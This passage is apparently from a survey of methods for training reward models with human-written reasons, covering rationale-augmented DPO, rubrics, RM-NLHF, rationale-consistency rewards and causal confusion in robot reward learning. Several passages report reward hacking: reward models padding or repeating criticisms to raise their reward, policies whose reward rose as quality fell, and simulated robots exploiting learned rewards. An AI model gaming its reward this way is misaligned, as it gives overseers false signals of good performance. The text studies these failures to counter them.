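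DPO with rationales avoids both problems. The policy writes no rationale when it answers, and the rationales came from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, including the policy itself. Just and colleagues also tested whether the content of the rationales matters. A policy trained on rationales shuffled so that each went with a different pair won less than 1% of comparisons against the policy trained on the original rationales. A policy trained on rationales with their meaning reversed won 10%.

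So the policy clearly learns something from the content of the rationales. But Just and colleagues didn't compare either altered version with plain DPO, and a win rate below 1% looks more like damage to the model than the loss of useful information. The tests show that bad rationales do harm, but they don't measure how much of the original gain came from good ones.

Their comparison of general and detailed rationales is more informative. General rationales mention broad qualities such as clarity or directness, while detailed ones refer to specifics of the two responses. The policy learned faster from the general ones, and the final results were similar. With another model, Zephyr 7B, general rationales beat plain DPO 55–58% of the time, while detailed ones only tied with it. Detailed rationales should have worked better if the reason for each particular choice were what mattered, so much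 of the benefit may come from repeating a few broad preferences thousands of times. Another possible explanation is that small models make more mistakes when they go into detail.

Just and colleagues offer a theoretical argument as well. It concerns the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's loss on its training data and on new data. With n training pairs, their upper bounds on the gap are

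- without rationales: √((2s² / n) × (I(θ; Z) + I(θ; S | Z)))
- with rationales: √((2s² / n) × (I(θ; Z) + δ + η)).

Here s limits how widely the loss can vary, and I(θ; Z) is the information that the trained model θ contains about which responses won. I(θ; S | Z) is the additional information it contains about the prompts and responses, and some of that information may be irrelevant. Rationales improve the bound if δ + η is smaller than I(θ; S | Z), where δ limits how much the model learns from the prompts and responses that isn't in the labels or rationales.

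The theorem can't explain why a rationale would teach a model more than a label. One problem is η, which limits how uncertain the rationale can be to someone who already knows the winner. For η to be small, the rationale must contain almost nothing except the name of the winner, so "B is better" would be ideal by this standard and "B is better because it warns about the tablets" would be worse. The theorem also assumes that the model sees a rationale when it predicts the winner, which the DPO policy never does.

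None of these experiments used reasons that people had written. *MM-RLHF* (2025) comes closer by training a critique-then-score model for images and text on expanded versions of human annotators' notes. *EnGRICH* (2026) goes further by measuring how many of the points in people's own feedback also appear in a model's critique.

### From single reasons to rubrics

The designs from 2024 now serve mainly as baselines. Many newer designs are reasoning reward models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to reach verdicts that match the human label and need no critiques as training data. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes such models as easier to interpret than those that output only a score, but less consistent from one run to the next.

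Another successor is the rubric, a list of criteria for judging answers to a prompt. Unlike a critique, which applies to one answer, a criterion such as "warns about interactions with the user's medication" can apply to any number of them. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) builds rubrics for generated images from ordinary comparisons. A model proposes five candidate rubrics for each labelled pair, a verifier keeps those that support the labelled winner, and a model then merges related criteria into a compact list. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) sets out the simplest way to turn a rubric into a reward, in which a judge scores the answer on each criterion and the reward is the weighted sum. If the warning has a weight of 5 and a friendly tone a weight of 1, response B gets 5 points for its warning and response A gets 1 for its tone.

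Rubrics can mislead a reward model just as critiques can. In experiments with 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, *C2* (2026) found that a reasoning reward model became less accurate when it used rubrics it had written. The paper proposes training on both helpful and misleading rubrics, so that the model can learn not to rely on every rubric. With this training, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 averaged 78.5%, matching an ordinary reasoning reward model of the same size that used rubrics from a model four times larger.

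## Right verdicts for the wrong reasons, and training on human reasons

Most reasoning reward models learn from verdicts alone, so their training doesn't check the reasons they write. With only two possible verdicts, a random guess is right half the time, and a shortcut such as always picking the longer response may be right more often.

Suppose a reward model judges the ibuprofen pair eight times. In three attempts, its reasoning identifies the warning missing from response A, and it correctly chooses B. In the other five, it compares only tone and length, and chooses B in two of them. Training only on the verdict makes all five correct attempts more likely, including the two based on tone and length. Over many pairs, this could teach the model to rely on shortcuts that happen to predict the label.

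In 2026 several groups began to reward the reasons as well as the verdicts, mostly using reasons people had written. Their reward models chose the right response more often than models trained on verdicts alone, and identified more of the faults people had found.

### How common the problem is

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measured how often models choose the right response for the wrong reasons, by comparing their criticisms with the annotators' on pairs from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right response, its criticisms were flawed 26% of the time. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model called RM-R1. But on a set of 500 mathematics problems, models very rarely reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. A mathematics problem has a huge number of possible answers, so a model is unlikely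 to reach the right one by luck.

In one of the paper's examples, the reward model compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It rates both as factually correct and prefers A for its structure. The annotator also prefers A, but because B inaccurately blames the revolution mainly on the weakness of Louis XVI.

Part of the contrast with mathematics comes from how reasons are judged. A mathematics solution counts as sound if its reasoning is valid, but a criticism counts as flawed if it doesn't resemble what the annotators wrote. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found a lower rate of wrong reasons with a different measure. They had Gemini 3 Pro merge the annotators' reasons into one explanation, pick out the deciding factors, and check whether each reward model had named them. By this test, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the wrong reasons for only 12.4% of its correct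 verdicts on HelpSteer3. Small models still did badly, with a rate of 45.8% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3.

A reward model's wrong reasons also seem to affect the policy trained with it. Lai and colleagues compared two reward models with similar accuracy on HelpSteer3 (74.1% and 74.7%). The first had the wrong reasons for 40% of its correct verdicts and the second for 59%. A policy trained with the first kept improving, while a policy trained with the second got much worse even as its reward rose. Across all their reward models, the quality of the trained policy correlated at 0.95 with the share of pairs where both verdict and reasons were right, but at only 0.37 with the share of right verdicts. However, they had only a handful of reward models, and had trained some of them to do well on the measure that includes reasons.

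### Where the human reasons come from

Nearly all of this work depends on the 10-to-50-word reasons that annotators wrote for HelpSteer3. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. People who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and people who judged code needed work experience as software engineers. Annotators could search the web to check facts, but the rules prohibited them from using language models, which might otherwise have written many of the "human" reasons.

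The guidelines probably shaped some of the reasons annotators gave. For example, the guidelines told them to consider whether code had enough comments and followed established styles, so an annotator who complained about missing comments may not have cared about them otherwise.

After discarding outlying grades, Wang and colleagues dropped any pair whose remaining three grades were more than two steps apart. Agreement on the grades they kept was very high, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but this was partly because they had discarded the outliers. The figure also covers only the grades, and two annotators can both write "much better" for quite different reasons.

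### Rewarding a match with human criticisms

The training method in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, called RM-NLHF, adds a bonus for criticisms that match the human ones. GPT-5 mini reads both sets, extracts the core criticisms and ignores minor complaints. It then calculates

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of the reward model's criticisms that match a human one, and recall is the share of the human criticisms that the reward model found. An F1 above 0.5 counts as a match. The reward is

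- 0 for a wrong verdict
- 1 for a right verdict without a match
- 1 + λ for a right verdict with a match,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Output in an invalid format gets −1.

With λ set to 1, the three sound attempts at the ibuprofen pair get 2, the two lucky ones get 1 and the three wrong ones get 0, so the eight attempts average 1. RM-NLHF trains with GRPO, which no longer reinforces the lucky attempts because they only match the average.

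A simpler bonus based on recall alone failed because the reward model learned to write far too many criticisms, which raised its reward and lowered its benchmark scores. F1 discourages this. If the annotator's only core criticism is the missing warning, and the reward model names it along with three other faults, recall is 1 but precision is 0.25, so F1 is 0.4 and there is no bonus. In long training runs, the model also learned to raise its reward by repeating the same criticism, so the matching prompt now tells GPT-5 mini to check for repeats.

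The choice of this measure rests on very little data. The researchers labelled 49 criticisms by hand as correct or incorrect, and tested how often each automatic method agreed with them:

| Method | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask directly whether the criticism is correct | 73% | 49% | 27% |
| Compare with all human criticisms (F1) | 86% | 78% | 76% |
| Compare with core human criticisms (F1) | 92% | 86% | 73% |

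Access to human criticisms clearly helped. The benefit of comparing only the core criticisms is less certain, because the advantage for GPT-5 mini comes from just four cases. With a sample of 49, the model's true accuracy could plausibly be from 73% to 93%.

Most preference data contain no human-written criticisms, so RM-NLHF also trains a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the prompt, both responses and the reward model's criticisms. MetaRM learns from HelpSteer3, where human criticisms supply the right answer, and then predicts the bonus for other pairs. In the main experiment, about 36,000 of the 164,000 training pairs had human criticisms. The reward model's criticisms change as it learns, so a MetaRM trained only at the start becomes steadily less accurate. The researchers therefore kept updating it on the reward model's new criticisms of HelpSteer3 pairs.

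The researchers tested MetaRM by hiding the human criticisms for half of HelpSteer3. Giving the bonus on the half with criticisms and rewarding only verdicts on the other half produced worse results than verdict-only training on all the data. They attribute this to conflicting rewards. When MetaRM supplied the missing bonuses, the results were about as good as with human criticisms for every pair.

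The gain in accuracy was modest. Over seven benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 63.4% with the bonus and 61.6% without it. (The paper gives 64.8% as the first figure, but its seven scores don't average to that.) The effect on policies looks larger. Four AI judges compared answers from two policies, one trained with each kind of reward model. On average, they preferred the RM-NLHF policy's answers 52.3% of the time, even though those answers were shorter, and the other policy's 39.4% of the time. The rest were ties.

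The criticisms also became more useful. When Gemini 2.5 Pro followed them to rewrite solutions to programming problems, it got 87.2% right with RM-NLHF's criticisms and 82.3% with the verdict-only model's. This is good evidence that the bonus taught the model to do more than imitate the annotators' style, because a criticism that only sounds human doesn't help an editor fix a program.

### Counting the reasons a model recovers

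RM-NLHF makes a yes-or-no decision about each set of criticisms. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, developed a finer measure in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They used GPT-5 to split annotators' comments into single points, such as "A leaves out the product's name", and to discard vague ones, such as "B is better". Their test set has 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, each with three to seven points.

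The reward model lists five reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. Another language model scores how well these match the human points, from 0 for no match to 1 for a full one. Naming a fault without locating it scores 0. Each of the model's reasons can match only one human point, so a broad statement such as "B follows the instructions better" can't collect credit for several. Rationale consistency is then

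(1 / N) × Σ (S / H),

where the sum runs over N pairs, H is the number of human points for a pair, and S is the highest total score that any one-to-one matching can give.

In one example, a user wants advertisements for something called Tips, about playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. The annotators preferred response B. Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, also chose B, but only o3 found most of the human points:

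| Human point | o3-mini | o3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A leaves out the name "Tips" | missed | found |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements | missed | missed |
| A's advertisements exceed 100 characters | missed | found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | missed | found |

o3-mini recovered 0 of 4 and o3 recovered 3 of 4. o3-mini credited B for stating that its advertisements were under 100 characters, but did not count the characters. It also credited B for its emoji and clearly labelled options.

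This pattern held across the test set, where the two models had similar accuracy but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best of the 19 models tested had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4.

Wang, Liu and colleagues call this fault "deceptive alignment", which is misleading. In AI safety research, the term usually means that a model pretends to share its developers' goals so that they won't change it. Here, o3-mini gave a superficial assessment that happened to reach the right verdict, and nothing in the experiments suggests that it intended to deceive.

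The human points also don't exactly match the reasons for the preference, because GPT-5's instructions are to keep only problems and errors, including those in the winning response. The last row of the table, for example, is a fault in B, so it can't be why the annotators preferred B. Rationale consistency therefore measures whether a model identifies the faults that people identified, which is slightly different from whether it weighs them as people did.

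### Training on verdicts and reasons together

To turn this measure into a training reward, Wang, Liu and colleagues multiplied two numbers:

reward = (average precision of the reasons) × (1 if the verdict is right, 0 if it is wrong).

Average precision is a standard score for ranked lists, such as search results. Each reason in the model's list that matches a human point contributes the share of reasons up to and including it that match. The score is the sum of these shares divided by the number of human points.

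Suppose annotators criticized response A for omitting the interaction and for recommending a dose without sending the user to a doctor. A model that lists these two criticisms first scores (1/1 + 2/2) / 2 = 1. A model that lists A's length and headings first, and these two criticisms third and fourth, scores (1/3 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.42. Either model would score 0 if its verdict were wrong.

This reward is stricter than RM-NLHF's. A correct verdict with no matching reasons gets 0, the same as a wrong verdict, so training discourages it whenever another attempt in the group did better. But the reward does little to stop a model from listing too many reasons, because extra reasons at the end of the list never lower the score and might match something.

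The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model. The last two rows give the scores of a policy trained with each reward model.

| Test | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 19.1% | 21.2% |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 62.0% | 69.1% |

JudgeBench tests whether a reward model can tell right answers from wrong ones in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Most of the gain on JudgeBench came from knowledge and code, with code rising from 76.2% to 95.2%, while mathematics didn't change. On RM-Bench, the biggest gain was in ordinary chat, from 68.7% to 74.9%. The policy's improvement in creative writing is well outside the margin of error, but its improvement on hard prompts is not.

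The two kinds of training had opposite effects on the reasons. The next table shows rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 and on 207 creative-writing pairs that a different group of people annotated.

| Test pairs | Before training | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer3 | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
| Creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |

Verdict-only training made the reasons worse. A developer who watched only the verdicts would have missed this, because both models earned nearly the same verdict reward throughout training. The combined reward helped a lot on HelpSteer3, the source of its training reasons. On creative writing, it improved on the starting model by only 0.014, which could easily be chance with so few pairs. Its main benefit there was avoiding the damage from verdict-only training.

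Wang, Liu and colleagues also found that, before training, 18% of the model's reasons praised one response without comparing it to the other. Verdict-only training raised this share to 62%, which suggests that the model often picked a winner and then found something to praise. With the combined reward, the share fell to 0.05%. Some of that drop was inevitable, because the human points contain only faults and praise could never match them.

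Verdict-only training doesn't always do this much harm. In Lai and colleagues' experiments on HelpSteer3, it raised the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons from 40.0% to 46.9% for a 14-billion-parameter model, but slightly lowered that share for an 8-billion-parameter model, from 45.8% to 44.6%.

When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons and not the verdict, the model gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. RM-NLHF reports a milder problem. Average accuracy fell from 63.4% to 62.8% when the model received the bonus for good criticisms even if its verdict was wrong.

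### Reference reasons written by a model

Human reasons are expensive, so some developers use a strong language model to write the reference reasons. Lai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro which response had won and asked it to explain why. For HelpSteer3, Gemini merged the annotators' own reasons instead. The reward model received a training reward of 1 if its verdict was right and its reasons agreed with the reference, and 0 otherwise. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this training cut the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons on HelpSteer3 to 29.2%. A policy trained with that reward model averaged 61.7 over eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for a policy whose reward model was trained on verdicts alone.

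A model that already knows the winner can always find a reason for it. To avoid this, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, hid the human label from the model that wrote their references, the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. It worked in four steps:

1. List the differences between the two responses, with quotations, and mark each as material or immaterial. Length and layout count as immaterial unless the user asked for them.
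2. Turn the material differences into a short rubric, without seeing the responses again.
3. Compare the responses on each criterion.
4. Weigh the results and choose a winner.

Chen and colleagues kept an assessment only if its verdict matched the human label and its quotations appeared in the responses. Like verdict-only training, this filter can accept a correct verdict reached for the wrong reason. If Qwen3.5 preferred response B to response A because A recommended taking ibuprofen with food, its verdict would match the label and its irrelevant reason would become a reference. Hiding the label and checking the quotations make this less likely but can't rule it out.

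The smaller reward model first learns all four steps by imitation. It then trains on a reward much like the one Wang, Liu and colleagues used, with a limit on the number of claims. If the reference contains three points, only the model's first three claims count. The table shows how an 8-billion-parameter model was affected when Chen and colleagues changed parts of the reward.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right verdicts with wrong reasons | Differences listed per pair |
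| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% | 3.2 |
| Then verdict only | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% | 2.5 |
| Then verdict plus reasons, added | 85.1% | 74.0% | 10.2% | 3.8 |
| Then full reward without the limit | 85.8% | 75.2% | 6.8% | 8.1 |
| Then full reward without one-to-one matching | 85.5% | 74.5% | 9.4% | 3.5 |
| Then full reward | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% | 3.3 |

Verdict-only training raised the score on RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench, which was designed to detect reward models that give style more weight than substance. Multiplying the rewards for verdicts and reasons worked better than adding them, because adding them let a model receive some reward for plausible reasons even when its verdict was wrong. Without the limit, the model listed more than twice as many differences, though its accuracy fell by less than a point.

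Chen and colleagues also checked the model on HelpSteer3 pairs where the annotators agreed. It recovered 79.6% of the key evidence, compared with 68.3% after imitation and 54.1% after verdict-only training. They describe this evidence as the human consensus, but another Qwen model, Qwen3.7-Max, wrote it in the format their reward model uses, so some of the agreement may arise because Qwen models produce similar evidence. The 79.6% can't be compared with the 0.372 that Wang, Liu and colleagues measured against points taken from people's own comments.

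### What a matching reason can and can't prove

Even the combined reward doesn't force a model to base its verdict on the reasons it lists. It could choose the winner by length and separately learn which complaints annotators tend to make. The failed experiment with reasons alone shows that a model's verdict need not follow from its reasons.

The improvement on JudgeBench is indirect evidence against this worry. The model writes its reasons before its verdict, and if they didn't affect the verdict, learning to write better ones probably wouldn't have helped it choose correctly. A direct test would change the responses, for example by adding the warning to response A. If the model still preferred B by as much as before, the missing warning didn't decide its verdict, even if its written reasons said so. Experiments that plant a surface feature in the training data come closer to such a test.

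Another objection is that a reward model may find a good reason that the annotators missed. Annotators can't list every fault of a long answer in 50 words. If a model identifies a dangerous dose that three annotators overlooked, it gets no credit, and its average precision falls if it lists the dose first. In the advertisement example, the user didn't say whether the limit was 100 characters or 100 words, and the annotators assumed characters. If the user meant words, neither response broke the limit, and a model that correctly pointed this out would lose a point.

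Lai and colleagues reply that strong models rarely fail their test, so good judges must mostly agree on the reasons. Gemini 3 Pro failed only 5.6% of the time, but this is weak support because it also wrote the references and did the grading. The failure rates of the thinking versions of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 12% each, are better evidence. Still, language models may agree with one another more than they agree with people.

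This makes the top score of about 0.4 for rationale consistency hard to interpret. The best models missed more than half of the human points, but their own reasons may still have been good. It would help to know what share of one annotator's points a second annotator makes independently, but Wang, Liu and colleagues don't report this. If it were also about 0.4, the best models would already be as good as people by this measure. People's stated reasons may not be their real ones either, in which case a perfect score would be a doubtful goal.

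Finally, a language model decides what counts as a match. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that two very different models, Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-R1, gave almost identical scores (R² = 0.983). The result therefore doesn't depend much on which model does the matching, but both could make the same mistakes. Their matching model also gets only the two lists of reasons, not the responses, so it can't check whether a claim is true. Chen and colleagues give their matching model the responses as well, and instruct it to give no credit for false claims.

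## Can reasons separate the intended quality from a surface feature?

A reward model that writes good reasons for its scores may still base those scores on response length. To check, researchers need a test in which they know what determined the preferences and can vary a surface feature separately. Most such tests use simulated robots or short classification tasks, where both conditions are easy to meet.

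*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A robot arm should pick up a box large enough to store toys. In every comparison, the annotator prefers a large red box to a small blue one. A reward model that uses only colour predicts all these choices correctly, but it picks the wrong box when the large one is blue and the small one is red. Researchers call this kind of reliance on a surface feature causal confusion.

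Suppose the reward model scores a box as

a × size + b × colour,

where size is 1 for large and 0 for small, and colour is 1 for red and 0 for blue. In training, the preferred box always leads by a + b, so the comparisons determine only that sum. A model with a = 4 and b = 0 has exactly the same loss as one with a = 0 and b = 4. After the colours are swapped, the large box leads by a − b, which is 4 for the first model and −4 for the second. More comparisons of the same kind can't separate the two models. If the annotator adds "because it is larger", only the first model fits.

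### Breaking the tie without words

One comparison between a large blue box and a small red one would also distinguish the two models, without anyone writing a reason. This approach is practical when a developer suspects a particular feature and can create pairs that separate it from the intended quality. If the suspected feature is length, the developer could ask a language model for a short answer that includes the warning about blood-pressure tablets and a long one that omits it. The approach is harder when nobody has thought of the feature, when the comparisons have already been collected, or when the feature and the quality naturally go together, as length and thoroughness do.

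A program can also search for informative comparisons. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) tests this in six small grid worlds. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. Still water often means the agent has reached its goal and stopped, but the agent could stop anywhere. The method picks the clip whose place in a ranking would reveal most about the reward model's weights, then collects comparisons until it can rank the clip.

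In four of the six worlds, this raised the trained agent's average reward by 40% or more over standard comparisons, but it made little difference in the other two. Each figure comes from only five runs, and the researchers call the statistical evidence "not particularly strong". Two older ways of choosing informative pairs often did no better than standard comparisons. A search like this needs exceptions to find, so no selection of pairs will help if every large box in the data is red. In the worlds where the goal was usually in one place or one colour, about 10% of the training layouts broke the pattern.

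### High accuracy, poor behaviour

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons it hasn't seen, but these typically contain the same correlations as the training data. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed how badly this test can mislead in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained reward models for simulated robots on 52,326 comparisons per task. A program chose each winner using the true reward, so the labels contained no mistakes. The table compares policies trained with the learned reward to those trained with the true reward.

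| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in most training clips. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so it gave even higher scores when the spoon went past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, clips with fast rotation happened to have slightly higher rewards, and the trained robot folded its arm and spun. After training on these scores, both robots behaved very differently from those in the comparison clips. Their policies scored higher on the learned reward than policies trained on the true reward.

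More comparisons helped with feeding, where success rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with the full set. Success on the other two tasks never exceeded 10%. The full set consisted of every possible pairing of just 324 clips, so the number of comparisons grew much faster than the variety of behaviour in them. This isn't a strong test of whether more varied pairs would have worked.

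Tien and colleagues didn't collect reasons, but they removed the inputs that had no effect on the true reward, which is like having a perfect list of what to ignore. This greatly improved reaching. It didn't help with feeding, because the reward model was misusing a relevant input, the distance to the mouth. Scratching still failed without the irrelevant inputs, but it improved drastically when they added an input that recorded whether the robot had scratched successfully. A reason such as "it scratched the itch" may not help much if the reward model can't yet detect scratching.

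### Giving the reason its own direction

Hwang and colleagues developed a method called ReCouPLe that builds the reason into the reward. A neural network converts each clip of a robot's behaviour, called a trajectory, into a vector φ. A frozen language model converts the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. The reward is φ · θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into two parts,

φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

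The first part is the projection of φ onto the direction of the reason, and the second is everything else. Taking the product of each part with θ gives two rewards, r∥ and r⊥, which add up to the total. Training reduces a weighted sum of three losses:

- The reason loss, −log σ(r∥(winner) − r∥(loser)), is the Bradley–Terry loss applied only to the part along the reason.
- The consistency loss, (r⊥(winner) − r⊥(loser))², penalises any difference in the rest of the reward.
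- A ratio penalty applies when |r∥| is more than a set fraction of |r∥| + |r⊥|. It stops the model from putting the whole reward along the reason.

For example, let ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (0.6, 0.8), with φ = (2, 1) for the winner and (1, 0) for the loser. The winner leads by 1.4, of which 0.6 lies along the reason and 0.8 does not. The plain loss depends only on this total. ReCouPLe's reason loss increases the 0.6 part, and its consistency loss reduces the 0.8 part. If the second coordinate represents colour, the model learns to stop using it.

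A softer version replaces the consistency loss with −log σ(d∥ − d⊥) plus the plain Bradley–Terry loss, where d∥ is the winner's lead in the part of the reward tied to the reason and d⊥ is its lead in the rest. The rest of the reward can then differ between trajectories, as long as the reason accounts for more of the winner's lead.

Hwang and colleagues tested ReCouPLe on a simulated robot that should handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in the pick-up and pull tasks and always blue in the place and push tasks. Each task had 1,000 comparisons, all with the reason "the cube is larger". The table gives the reward models' accuracy after the colours were swapped, averaged over three runs.

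| Training | Pick (2 tasks) | Place (2 tasks) | Pick (4 tasks) | Push (4 tasks) | Place (4 tasks) | Pull (4 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons on that task only | 54.0% | 83.0% | 54.0% | 98.7% | 83.0% | 86.7% |
| Comparisons on all the tasks | 60.0% | 82.0% | 70.7% | 100% | 84.0% | 90.7% |
| Same, with the reason as a second task | 62.0% | 80.0% | 70.0% | 98.0% | 80.7% | 91.3% |
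| ReCouPLe | 82.0% | 94.0% | 77.3% | 100% | 88.0% | 86.0% |
| ReCouPLe, softer version | 63.3% | 80.7% | 60.0% | 100% | 80.7% | 86.7% |

On the picking task, ReCouPLe reached 82% accuracy, compared with 54% for comparisons alone. ReCouPLe also learned from the placing task, so 60% is the fairer baseline. Adding the reason as a second task, with its own Bradley–Terry loss on φ · ψ, gave only 62%, because nothing stopped the model from using colour as well.

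ReCouPLe did worse than every other method on pulling. Its average lead over comparisons alone on picking and placing also shrank as the training became more varied, from 17 points with two tasks to about 5 with four. The smaller lead supports the argument for varied data, though reasons still helped.

The advantage was larger when the reward model received camera images instead of the cubes' measurements. With images, models trained on comparisons from a single task averaged 32% after the swap, and 5% on pulling, so they were relying on colour. With four tasks, models trained on comparisons averaged 70%, those that used the reason as a second task averaged 89%, and ReCouPLe averaged 98%.

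### Why the projection works

ReCouPLe's losses don't specify that the reason "the cube is larger" is about size. In the reward model, that reason is only a fixed direction. If the larger cube were red in every task, the network could represent redness along that direction and still satisfy all three losses.

The contrast between tasks probably rules this out. The same reason accompanies a red winner in picking and a blue winner in placing, and size is the simplest feature that fits both. A model trained on comparisons from both tasks has this evidence too, but it can learn a separate rule for each task, such as "red for picking, blue for placing". ReCouPLe makes separate rules harder to learn because it requires both preferences to lie along the same direction. If this is right, the reason helps mainly by showing that the two preferences have the same basis.

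Replacing "the cube is larger" with an unrelated sentence in both tasks would test this explanation. If accuracy stayed at 82%, the meaning of the words would not matter. Hwang and colleagues don't report that test, but they did replace the sentence with 16 paraphrases, and accuracy on picking rose to 86.7%, so the exact wording doesn't seem to matter. Including the right words isn't enough by itself, because every method used task descriptions that already mentioned the "larger cube".

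Without the consistency loss, average accuracy with two tasks fell from 87% to 73%, close to the 71% that comparisons alone achieved. So most of the improvement came from preventing other features from explaining the choice.

The quality of the reasons is therefore very important. A program generated all of them from the true reward, so in the cube tasks none were wrong or incomplete. If an annotator gave a wrong or incomplete reason, the same loss would train the model to ignore something that mattered.

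In a second experiment, a robot pushed a puck to a goal, and the reasons were more varied. The program chose among components of the true reward, such as getting the puck closer to the goal, and usually picked one that strongly favoured the winner. The background colour matched the preference in training, and this match was reversed in the test. The softer version did best, with 79% and 90% on the two tasks, compared with 37% and 23% for comparisons from both tasks.

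ReCouPLe may not need a reason for every comparison. Accuracy on picking was 78% with reasons on only a quarter of the pairs and 77% with reasons on half. But even with a quarter of the pairs, the same sentence was repeated 250 times per task. When annotators have dozens of different reasons, each one will appear much less often.

### What people leave unmentioned

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, use reasons to create the varied pairs missing from the data. If an annotator prefers the large red box "because it is larger", they infer that colour didn't matter, swap the colours and add a comparison in which a large blue box is preferred to a small red one. If the options differ in m unmentioned features, the method can add up to 2^m − 1 such comparisons, one for each combination of swaps.

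They also ask people to compare the options feature by feature, for instance whether they prefer the colour of A or of B. The reward model is a weighted sum of scores for single features, and its loss is

(1 − β) × (loss on whole options) + β × (loss on single features),

where both parts use the Bradley–Terry formula and β is 0.5.

A feature that the annotator doesn't mention may still matter. Suppose response B in the ibuprofen example also gave a safe dose while A gave a dangerous one, but the annotator mentioned only the warning. Swapping the doses would create a version of B with a dangerous dose and still label it the winner. Peng and colleagues take some care here by swapping only the values that appear in the pair, instead of assuming that a feature never matters. They also point out that swaps are harder with text, since a program can't simply exchange how toxic two responses are.

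They first tested the method on imaginary mushrooms with six features, such as colour and smell, using simulated annotators. It needed fewer examples than comparisons to learn accurate rewards, especially when only one feature mattered. It also beat comparisons on a flight-booking task that used descriptions written by real people. GPT-4 read each description and identified which of eight features, such as price or number of stops, the person cared about.

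In a user study, 36 people judged mushrooms, 12 using each format. Rewards trained on their answers followed the same pattern as in the simulation. But participants were given the reward functions and learned to calculate each mushroom's score, so unlike annotators judging by their own preferences, they knew exactly which features mattered.

People who compared every feature found the work harder, more frustrating and slower than plain comparisons. People who also described the important features in words reported no significant increase in any of these, which is surprising because they seem to have had at least as much to do. With only 12 people per format, chance could explain the difference, and the study could easily have missed a real increase in effort.

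### Tests with text

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, tested human reasons in text classification. They trained GPT-3 on 1,000 examples of each task, selected so that a surface feature perfectly predicted the label. When the feature was length, for instance, every offensive post in the training data was long and every inoffensive one was short. They trained one version to give only the label and another to write an explanation first. The table shows accuracy on test data without the planted pattern.

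| Task | No planted feature: label only | No planted feature: with explanation | Length planted: label only | Length planted: with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick the more plausible sentence | 97.0% | 95.6% | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Check a factual claim | 84.2% | 85.0% | 60.4% | 80.2% |
| Decide whether one sentence implies another | 91.6% | 89.2% | 69.8% | 76.2% |
| Identify offensive posts | 79.0% | 75.0% | 50.4% | 53.4% |

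Explanations helped greatly with factual claims, but on offensive posts both versions did little better than guessing. Across all tasks and planted features, explanations raised accuracy by an average of 6.9 points. When no feature was planted, they lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks. In a further test on sentence implication, explanations helped only when the feature's correlation with the label exceeded about 0.8. Length probably doesn't predict the preferred response that reliably in most preference data.

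Some of the benefit did not depend on the content of the explanations. On two tasks, real explanations added 10.25 points, while explanations taken from other examples with the same label added 2.85. Ludan and colleagues suggest that even irrelevant text may distract the model from the planted feature.

*Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) reports less encouraging results with smaller models. The study used correlations that already existed in two datasets, such as words that often went with a particular answer, rather than planted features. On questions where those correlations pointed to the wrong answer, one model trained on 1,000 examples had an accuracy of 73.8% without reasons, 75.9% with human reasons and 71.3% with shuffled reasons. With more training data, reasons often made models rely on the correlations more.

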